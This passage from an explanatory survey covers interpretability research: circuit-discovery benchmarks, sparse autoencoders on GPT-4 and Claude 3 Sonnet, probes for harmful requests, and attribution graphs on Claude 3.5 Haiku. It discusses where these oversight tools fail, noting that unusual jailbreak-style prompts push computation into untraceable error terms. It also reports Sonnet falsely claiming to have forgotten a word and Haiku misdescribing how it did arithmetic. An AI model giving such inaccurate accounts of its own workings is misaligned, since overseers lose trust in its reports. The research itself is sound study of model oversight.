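The heads' queries and keys seem to mix information about an item's position with information about its letter. With new labels, they point in roughly the same directions as before, but less strongly. The labels shouldn't matter if the heads used only position, such as being second, and the compressed version should fail completely on other letters if the heads used only the letter, such as B.

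Lieberum and colleagues also wrote the heads' behaviour as a short piece of code, in which a variable holding the number of the correct item selects the letter to copy. They admit that the variable's name is right only as a first approximation. For example, one can't tell from the code what the heads do with options labelled 1, 2, C and D. They suggest using code-like descriptions for a rough account of a whole circuit and the original matrices for anything more detailed, but using the matrices gives up much of the simplicity an explanation is supposed to provide.

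### Automatic searches in larger models

Sorting heads by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate the search. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared automatic methods in a benchmark that includes the task with two names and several kinds of multiple-choice questions. Their faithfulness score f works like loss recovered, but with a logit difference in place of the loss and a fully ablated network as the baseline. A method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. If C_k is the circuit with a share k of the connections, the benchmark calculates two scores:

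CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Circuits score well on CPR if they do the task well, even if they do it better than the network. CMD measures how far a circuit's performance is from the network's in either direction, so 0 is best. Earlier work often mixed the goals of doing the task well and matching the network. CMD is the relevant score for explanation, since an explanation should include heads that hurt performance.

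One of the best methods estimates the effect of patching every connection from a few runs, because exact patching takes too long in large models. It has these CMD scores:

| Model | Two names | Simple multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.03 | Not tested (model 6% accurate) |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Random circuits score about 0.7. On the task with two names, the method does as well on a model with 8 billion parameters as on GPT-2 small. It does worse on harder questions, scoring 0.22 for Llama on a set of challenging school science questions.

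Failures in small circuits barely affect these scores, even though small circuits are the ones a person could hope to understand. CMD is an area measured across circuit sizes, and circuits with 20% to 100% of the connections make up 80% of that range. A method whose circuits fail completely at 2% of the connections and work perfectly from 5% would still score about 0.03. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports results at a single size, 5% of the connections in GPT-2. With a simpler search method, faithfulness ranged from −0.85 to 0.40 on the type of sentence used to find the circuit. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored −0.62 on sentences with three.

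A good score also doesn't prove that a method has found the right connections. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit for the two-name task and checked whether the methods ranked its connections above the others. The method in the table got about 71% of these comparisons right, compared with 50% for guessing. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped in a later competition on the same benchmark.

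The benchmark does support part of the Chinchilla account. Mueller and colleagues looked for directions in the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that represent the position of the right answer among the options. When they swapped these between easy science questions, the models chose the predicted letter 88% and 84% of the time in the best layers. They included only questions the models had answered correctly, so the results don't cover errors.

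More realistic tasks may also need larger circuits. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applied the criteria of Wang and colleagues to a model that learns labels from examples in its prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's preference for the right label. A set of 189 did better than the intact model, so it counted as complete, but it was far from minimal. Circuits are much smaller in weight-sparse models, which researchers train to have few connections.

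### What the larger model and the narrow tasks cost

Researchers can find important components in large models, but they understand less about what those components do and how earlier parts of the model lead to them than they do in small models. The explanation of GPT-2 small runs from the names in the sentence to the output. The one for Chinchilla mostly starts after the model has settled on an answer, and nobody tested it for completeness or minimality. Someone who wants to know whether a model's answers can be trusted would care most about the missing account of how it reaches them. Lieberum and colleagues did test how far their description holds when the prompts change, which revealed more about its limits than a faithfulness score on the original questions would have.

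Both studies also explain only a choice between options the researchers picked. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%, and most of the rest goes to words other than the two names. The logit difference excludes those words, so it doesn't show why the model predicts a name at all. Lieberum and colleagues compared the four letters only with one another, and left out components that only lead the model to answer with a letter.

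The labels for the heads also come from these tasks. Most of the name movers, including the negative and backup ones, also affect predictions on repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain no names. There is no evidence about what the Chinchilla heads do on ordinary text.

Wang and colleagues used their explanation to predict a weakness. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, a second "Mary" should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%. But they couldn't fully explain the new errors. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", and none of the sentences the researchers had used to find the circuit contained one.

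## Sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

A circuit for one type of sentence covers only a small part of what a model does. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each tried to cover much more of a commercial model by using sparse autoencoders to list the features that one of its layers represents on any text. They found millions of features, many with a recognisable meaning. But when OpenAI replaced the layer's activations in GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model became much worse at predicting text.

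### How a sparse autoencoder works

The input is an activation vector x, such as the residual stream at one position halfway through the model. An encoder calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder adds the features up to approximate x:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i

The autoencoder learns the encoder weights w_i and b_i, the direction d_i of each feature, and a constant b. It has many more features than x has dimensions, so there are endless ways to write x as a sum of them. Training favours sums with few active features by minimising

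loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of d_i because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making all activations tiny and all directions long.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Then x can be written as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both are exact, but with λ = 1 the penalty is 7 using two features and 5 using one. Training can lower the loss by reducing the activation from 5 to 4.5. The reconstruction error is then 0.25 and the penalty 4.5, for a total of 4.75, down from 5. The penalty therefore makes activations systematically too small, a problem known as shrinkage.

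OpenAI avoided shrinkage by dropping the penalty. Its autoencoder keeps the k largest activations, sets the rest to zero, and trains only on the reconstruction error. In the example, with k = 1, it keeps the third feature at its full value of 5. If x were (3, 5), the closest reconstruction using this feature alone would be 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64). The remainder, (−0.48, 0.36), is the error term.

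### 16 million features on GPT-4

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4. Large autoencoders tend to accumulate dead features, which no longer activate on any text. In some of OpenAI's tests, up to 90% of features died. The researchers reduced this to 7% by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

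They then replaced the residual stream at this layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured GPT-4's loss. The reconstruction avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by setting the stream to zero. But GPT-4's loss was still as high as that of a model trained with only 10% of its pretraining compute.

This applies the scale Greenblatt had proposed to a real model, and the result supports his criticism of loss recovered as a metric. The 98.2% looks good mainly because setting the whole residual stream to zero raises the loss so much.

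The result also covers only one layer, while the rest of GPT-4 ran as usual. Using reconstructions at every layer would presumably reduce performance more, because errors from earlier layers would carry into later ones.

A larger dictionary helps, but there seems to be a limit. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted this formula for the share of variance that an autoencoder with n features, k of them active, leaves unexplained:

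exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second part doesn't depend on n, so adding features can't reduce it. With 128 active features, the formula gives:

| Features in the dictionary | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 28% |
| 16 million | 23% |
| 1 billion | 20% |
| No limit | 18% |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond any dictionary that OpenAI trained, so they are only as accurate as the formula. The researchers hadn't been sure that the error would have a floor. One explanation they suggest is that activations contain noise or another kind of structure that a short sum of features can't capture. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

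Allowing more active features would lower the error floor but make the explanation less simple. A dictionary can also have no error and explain nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large one could reconstruct every activation with a single feature by having a separate entry for each activation.

The features also need accurate descriptions. In earlier work, one feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "stop" still scored highly on an automated test because the test barely penalised overly broad descriptions. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues therefore tried the stricter test that Gao's essay later recommended, using sets of short token patterns as descriptions. These did better than explanations based only on pairs of adjacent tokens, which are a weak baseline. For GPT-4, the team reported that a large fraction of randomly sampled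 feature activations did not yet fit a single clear meaning.

### 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three autoencoders with a sparsity penalty on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
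| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% in the error term.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" is best known for a feature that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and even on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. To check descriptions of features like this one, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade how well about 1,000 passages matched each description. When the bridge feature was strongly active, the text was almost always about the bridge. It was also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had picked the features in this test for being easy to describe. They found it much harder to measure whether a feature is active every time its concept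 comes up, and made only basic checks of this.

The most thorough example from the Claude 3 Sonnet study is a feature for errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It was also active on division by zero and invalid function inputs. When the researchers forced the feature to a high value on correct code, Sonnet generated a false error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, Sonnet predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. The name "code error" therefore fits both what activates the feature and how the feature affects Sonnet's output.

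Many of these interventions set a feature to five or ten times its normal maximum. At ten times, the bridge feature made Sonnet identify itself as the bridge. This shows that the direction can strongly affect the output, but it reveals less about the feature's role at ordinary strength. Switching a feature off is more informative about that role. Given "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", Sonnet tends to continue with "sad". Two features contributed most to this answer, one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. These weren't the two most active features. A feature for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone" were among the most active but had less influence on the answer. A list of the most active features can be a poor guide to what caused a model's answer.

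The features also largely provide new information rather than relabelling neurons. In a random sample, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers. In an automated comparison, random features were significantly easier to describe than random neurons.

### Concepts that the dictionary lacks

Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs and dozens of streets in many of them, but in their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. To search for a concept's feature, they gave Sonnet a short phrase naming the concept, took the five most active features on the last token, and had Sonnet describe them. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about that concept.

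"Scaling Monosemanticity" ran the same search on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts of each. Whether a concept had a feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. With 12 million live features, a concept had about an even chance of having one if it made up slightly less than one in 12 million words. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion words would need a dictionary with about a billion live features for the same chance.

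Information can be present in the reconstruction even if the dictionary has no single feature for it. For example, the features "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City, but a researcher searching the dictionary would find no feature for the city itself.

This is a problem for safety research if the most important concepts are rare in ordinary text. One reason for hope, according to Templeton and colleagues, is that many features respond both to general discussion of a topic and to concrete examples of it. Their feature for security vulnerabilities, for instance, is active on text about vulnerabilities and on code that contains one. A dictionary trained on general discussions of a danger might therefore also detect actual instances of it.

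"Scaling Monosemanticity" says it is quite likely that the features it found are orders of magnitude fewer than all those in Sonnet. In the paper's view, finding all of them in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet did. So the method covers much more of a model than a circuit for one task does, but its coverage of even a single layer is far from complete.

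### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary adds new features and also divides old ones. Anthropic's smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the medium one has two, and the largest has eleven that are more specific. Researchers call this division feature splitting. The two larger dictionaries also contain a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

Splitting would be harmless if larger dictionaries always described the same things in more detail. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the stronger claim that there is a unique and complete list of basic features for autoencoders to find. They moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and found some that the smaller one had missed altogether, so small dictionaries are incomplete.

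They then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, to see whether those features break down into parts. Features from large dictionaries were often combinations of features from smaller ones. For example, a hypothetical feature for French novelists might be roughly the sum of one for France and one for novelists. A larger dictionary can therefore add entries for compounds instead of more basic features, so increasing dictionary size doesn't lead towards a set of smallest units.

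Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for such units by other methods or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. The second option is sensible for practical work, but it makes part of the explanation depend on the researcher's choice. A question like "how many features does this model have for deception?" has no answer until someone picks a dictionary. Anthropic's researchers similarly warn that some of their results could change if another dictionary grouped concepts related to dishonesty differently.

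### What is in the error term

If the error term consisted only of rare features that the dictionary hasn't learned, a large enough dictionary would remove it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for evidence of this in autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

They fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the original activation, so that

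x − x̂ ≈ B x

The prediction typically accounted for about half of the variance in the error, though this ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. A linear formula predicted the size of the error even better, accounting for 70% to 95% of its variation. Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. The errors are therefore far from random, and the autoencoders seem to largely fail to learn whole groups of directions.

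Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that B predicts the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. In the middle layers, with a fixed number of active features, only the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew. In a hypothetical example, a small dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, split equally between linear and nonlinear error. A much larger dictionary might leave 20% unexplained, but the nonlinear error would still be 15%. If this trend continues, nonlinear error will make up a growing share of the unexplained variance as dictionaries grow.

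The pattern was less clear in other layers, where the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew. But the pattern and the floor in OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 suggest that larger dictionaries alone won't make these reconstructions exact.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the model ignores the nonlinear error as noise. They added each part of the error back to the reconstruction and ran the model. Each part recovered roughly the share of the loss expected from its size, so the model depends on the nonlinear part.

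It is less certain that the nonlinear error differs in kind from the linear error. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each separately, the autoencoders failed to explain 59% of the nonlinear error and 54% of the linear error. The features from the linear error were also about 5 percentage points more interpretable. These differences fit the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features, but they are small.

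Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had limited success. A better method for choosing the active features lowered the total error slightly but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Autoencoders on earlier parts of the model could account for up to about 10% of the total error. Researchers who build explanations from features therefore still have to include a large error term that they can partly predict but can't interpret.

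### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once said its two main goals were to build larger sparse autoencoders and to do basic research on how they work. In March 2025, the team published negative results and said it would give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Because nobody has a list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether dictionaries help with a practical task, detecting harmful user requests.

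They compared two kinds of classifier on the chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. One was a linear probe that used all the dimensions of the residual stream, and the other used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. If these features match the concepts that the model uses, the second classifier should detect harmful intent and ignore accidental patterns in the training examples. The team therefore expected it to do better on unfamiliar prompts.

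The classifiers were trained on 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Other examples contained harmful text in a harmless task, such as counting the words in the text. The main test used 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that hadn't appeared in training.

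The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where the score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A classifier using a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

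The team also tested fidelity more directly by training a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction. It scored about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar prompts and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 lower after the extra training on chat data. This probe can use every feature at once, so the choice of a few features doesn't explain the drop. Some of the information about harmful intent was in the error term.

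Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary might not help. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions or represent them badly. It may also represent the accidental patterns as well as the real ones, in which case using a small set of features would not favour the real ones. They are no longer sure that an ideal autoencoder should beat a probe on this task. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how well current dictionaries work as detectors than about whether the model has readable features.

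*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion after testing many datasets, including ones with few examples or unreliable labels. Autoencoder features sometimes outperformed standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

Smith and colleagues also criticised the common practice of measuring a dictionary's readability by averaging the scores of all its features. A dictionary could have a million features for specific pairs of words and a few thousand unreadable features that account for nearly all of the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent, but most of the features active on any given text would be unreadable. They recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

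### Finding things nobody was looking for

The strongest case for incomplete dictionaries is that they can reveal something researchers wouldn't have thought to look for. In the same project, Smith and colleagues found that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could get many prompts right without detecting any harm. The team removed this and similar patterns from the data before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probes too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can also find such flaws.

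In Anthropic's example, a user told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and the model claimed to have done so, although it had no means of erasing the word from the conversation. Templeton and colleagues looked at the features active just before the answer and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they set it to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet repeated the word and said that it couldn't forget. They say they might not have predicted that this feature would be involved, so they might never have trained a probe for it.

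In a few cases, they also compared features with directions calculated from the same pairs of examples, at most a few, that they had used to find the features. They couldn't tell what these directions meant from the text that activated them, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as intended. DeepMind's result seems to differ because its probes had thousands of labelled examples. A dictionary is most useful when researchers have few examples or don't know what they are looking for. When they can name the concept and collect enough examples, a probe needs fewer resources and usually works better.

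An incomplete dictionary can therefore help researchers find a hidden behaviour, but it is much less useful for ruling one out. The relevant concept might be too rare to have an entry, split across several entries, or left in the error term.

Researchers have kept working on the method since then. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls it reasonable to pursue more ambitious autoencoders, as long as nobody concludes from this that current ones are great. Smith and colleagues wanted future work to address known defects rather than slightly improve reconstruction. Ladner and Althoff (2026) did work of this kind by training against worst-case errors, although they tested this on GPT-2. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited a case at Anthropic in which simple steering of a model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

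The question of fidelity was still open in 2026. In the abstract of a copy of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper posted that May, the researchers acknowledge that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. Even a perfect dictionary for one layer would list what the model represents there without showing how earlier layers produced it or how later ones use it. To trace those steps, researchers have used transcoders, which approximate what a layer computes.

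## Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on how a model's features affect one another across layers to produce an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Circuit Tracing* and tested it mostly on an 18-layer research model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. By their rough estimate, the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They took their case studies from that quarter, so the examples below show the method at its best.

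### Transcoders and the replacement model

Tracing a computation through an MLP with sparse autoencoder features is hard because each feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this problem by training transcoders to predict an MLP's output from its input. If researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed, one feature's direct effect on a later feature's input is linear, so they can calculate it exactly. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) notes that one forward and one backward pass are then enough to find and evaluate a circuit.

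Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ' ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ'→ℓ} a^{ℓ'}

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ contains the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷ^ℓ approximates the output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. Because each feature can write to many layers, a single feature can represent a concept that the model carries through ten layers, where ordinary transcoders might need ten copies. In one example, this shortened the average path between the prompt and the answer from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

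The largest cross-layer transcoders had these properties:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

A replacement model substitutes the transcoder's output for every MLP and keeps the original attention heads. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. It was also much harder than OpenAI's test on GPT-4, which replaced activations at a single layer. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts can't serve as an explanation of it. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Haiku, whose transcoder has nearly twice the reconstruction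 error.

### Building a graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt:

1. They run the original model and save its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream.
2. They run the transcoder on the same activations. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's.
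3. They calculate how much each token, active feature and error term contributes directly to every later feature and to the output. This is the attribution graph.
4. They prune the graph to its most influential parts.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".
6. They change some of these features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

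After the second step, the error terms guarantee that the corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. If an MLP outputs 10 in some dimension and the transcoder outputs 7, the error term adds the missing 3. If the transcoder had output 1, the error term would have added 9.

The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

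A_(s→t) = a_s w_(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w_(s→t) adds up all the linear paths between the two, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The target's total input is the sum of these contributions. For example, a "Texas" feature might receive 5 from "Dallas" features, 2 from an error term and −1 from something else, for a total of 6.

Nothing feeds into an error term, so the trail ends there. To measure how often this happens, Ameisen and colleagues take the size of each contribution, ignore its sign, and scale the contributions to each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

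B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose an answer gets 60% of its input from a feature and 40% from an error term, and the feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error term. Then 45% of the influence on the answer (0.6 × 0.75) comes from the prompt, and the other 55% comes from error terms.

In an 18-layer model's graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" (the answer is "telephone"), 61% of the influence led back to the prompt and 39% started in error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% led back to the prompt. The completeness score, a more lenient measure, was 0.80 for the same graph. It counts each step whose immediate inputs are known, even if those inputs can't be fully traced back to the prompt.

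Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 of the connections, and lowers completeness by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, the researchers compared several pruning levels:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

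The diagrams in the two papers are simpler still. They merge features into supernodes and leave out parts the researchers considered necessary but boring, such as features that indicate a prompt is about mathematics. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain. The completeness scores therefore apply only to the more detailed graphs, which few people would find easy to read.

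### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving the capital of Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains both an indirect and a direct route to the answer "Austin". In the indirect route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features. "Dallas" features also contribute directly to the answer.

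Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself:

| Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

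The most convincing test replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, leaving the word "Dallas" in place. The model then answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer, so the intermediate step must affect the output. The experiment doesn't show how often the memorised link alone would have produced "Austin".

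Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they seem. Because the direct contributions are linear and the researchers kept attention fixed during these tests, suppressing a feature is almost certain to affect the features directly connected to it. The effects further along and on the answer are the informative ones. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, which reduces the risk of fitting the explanation to the results. However, they typically tried the intervention at several layers and used the one where it had the largest effect.

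Setting a feature to zero often wasn't enough to change the output meaningfully, so the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism. If so, the "Texas" supernode is only part of how Haiku represents Texas, and the rest may be in the error terms or in features that the researchers didn't include.

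### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Feature labels are easiest to check on addition, because researchers can run every problem with two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot exactly which ones activate a feature. Haiku answers all 10,000 problems correctly.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two main routes. One estimates the answer, with features for "about 36 plus about 60" that lead to "about 92". The other works out the last digit, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" that leads to "ends in 5". Together they give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

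Features like "6 plus 9" work like entries in a table of memorised sums. A network of this kind needs them because a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Write f(a, b) for the total input to a feature that should detect when a + b = 5. Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

since both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above its threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the answer isn't 5. The model has to detect narrower combinations before it can represent the sum.

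When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98 with high confidence. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", Haiku answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1. The graph contains no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, which is a different process from learning to do arithmetic.

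The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in quite different contexts. In one academic citation, Haiku had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

Even for addition, the researchers made numerous mistakes when they labelled features only from text examples, as they must for most features. For example, they first thought the "6 plus 9" feature detected any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be much less reliable for features with vaguer subjects, such as the many related to refusing a request. Neither the completeness score nor the error terms measure these labelling mistakes.

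### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph shows features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line begins. Language models produce one token at a time, so Haiku could have improvised the second line and chosen a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Haiku write a line that led naturally to "habit". Changing the planned word at other positions had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the next line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

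These experiments are good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but they don't show that it always does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Because the transcoder's dictionary of features is incomplete, it is impossible to tell whether Haiku improvised in the other poems or planned using features the transcoder lacked.

### What the graph leaves out

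Because the method takes the attention patterns from the original model, a graph can show what information moved between positions, but not why. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why Haiku attended to it, which earlier work on induction heads had explained in much smaller models. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but doesn't show how Haiku identified B as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes many of their graphs essentially useless.

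A graph also includes only active features, although inactive ones can matter too. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, researchers may need to know what switched these features off. They found this mechanism by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Without such a comparison, they would have had to guess which of tens of millions of inactive features to examine.

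A graph for one prompt also doesn't show which of its parts carry over to other prompts. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features they had classed as multilingual were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a general "say 'during'" feature using twelve prompts that Haiku completes with that word. No feature was active on all twelve, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew.

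In principle, researchers could avoid this problem by studying the connections between features directly, since part of each connection is the same on every prompt. This approach had some success with addition. Elsewhere, many of the strongest connections joined features that were never active together in the sample, so these connections probably don't affect what the model does.

In some cases the error terms hide nearly all of the computation. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Attackers deliberately write unusual prompts like this, and a transcoder is likely to do worst on text unlike its training data.

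Like Greenblatt, Lindsey and colleagues distinguish between finding a problem and ruling one out. They think the method may catch some dangerous reasoning by luck, but they say there is a very significant chance of missing it. A search that finds nothing would therefore justify only "a very modest update" towards believing that a model is safe.

### Explaining where attention goes

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added part of what was missing. Before a head converts its attention scores into shares, the score between two positions is

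score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the position that attends, x_k is the stream at the position it may attend to, and W_QK is a matrix of learned weights. If each stream is a sum of features plus a constant and an error term, the score splits into one term for every pair of components. With 200 active features at each position, a single head has 40,000 pairs of features, which the researchers rank by size.

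For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads combined a general search for names with a specific search for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from this search, Haiku suggested generic names for an aunt instead. The standard account of induction doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, but in Haiku meaning seems to matter as well, at least on this prompt.

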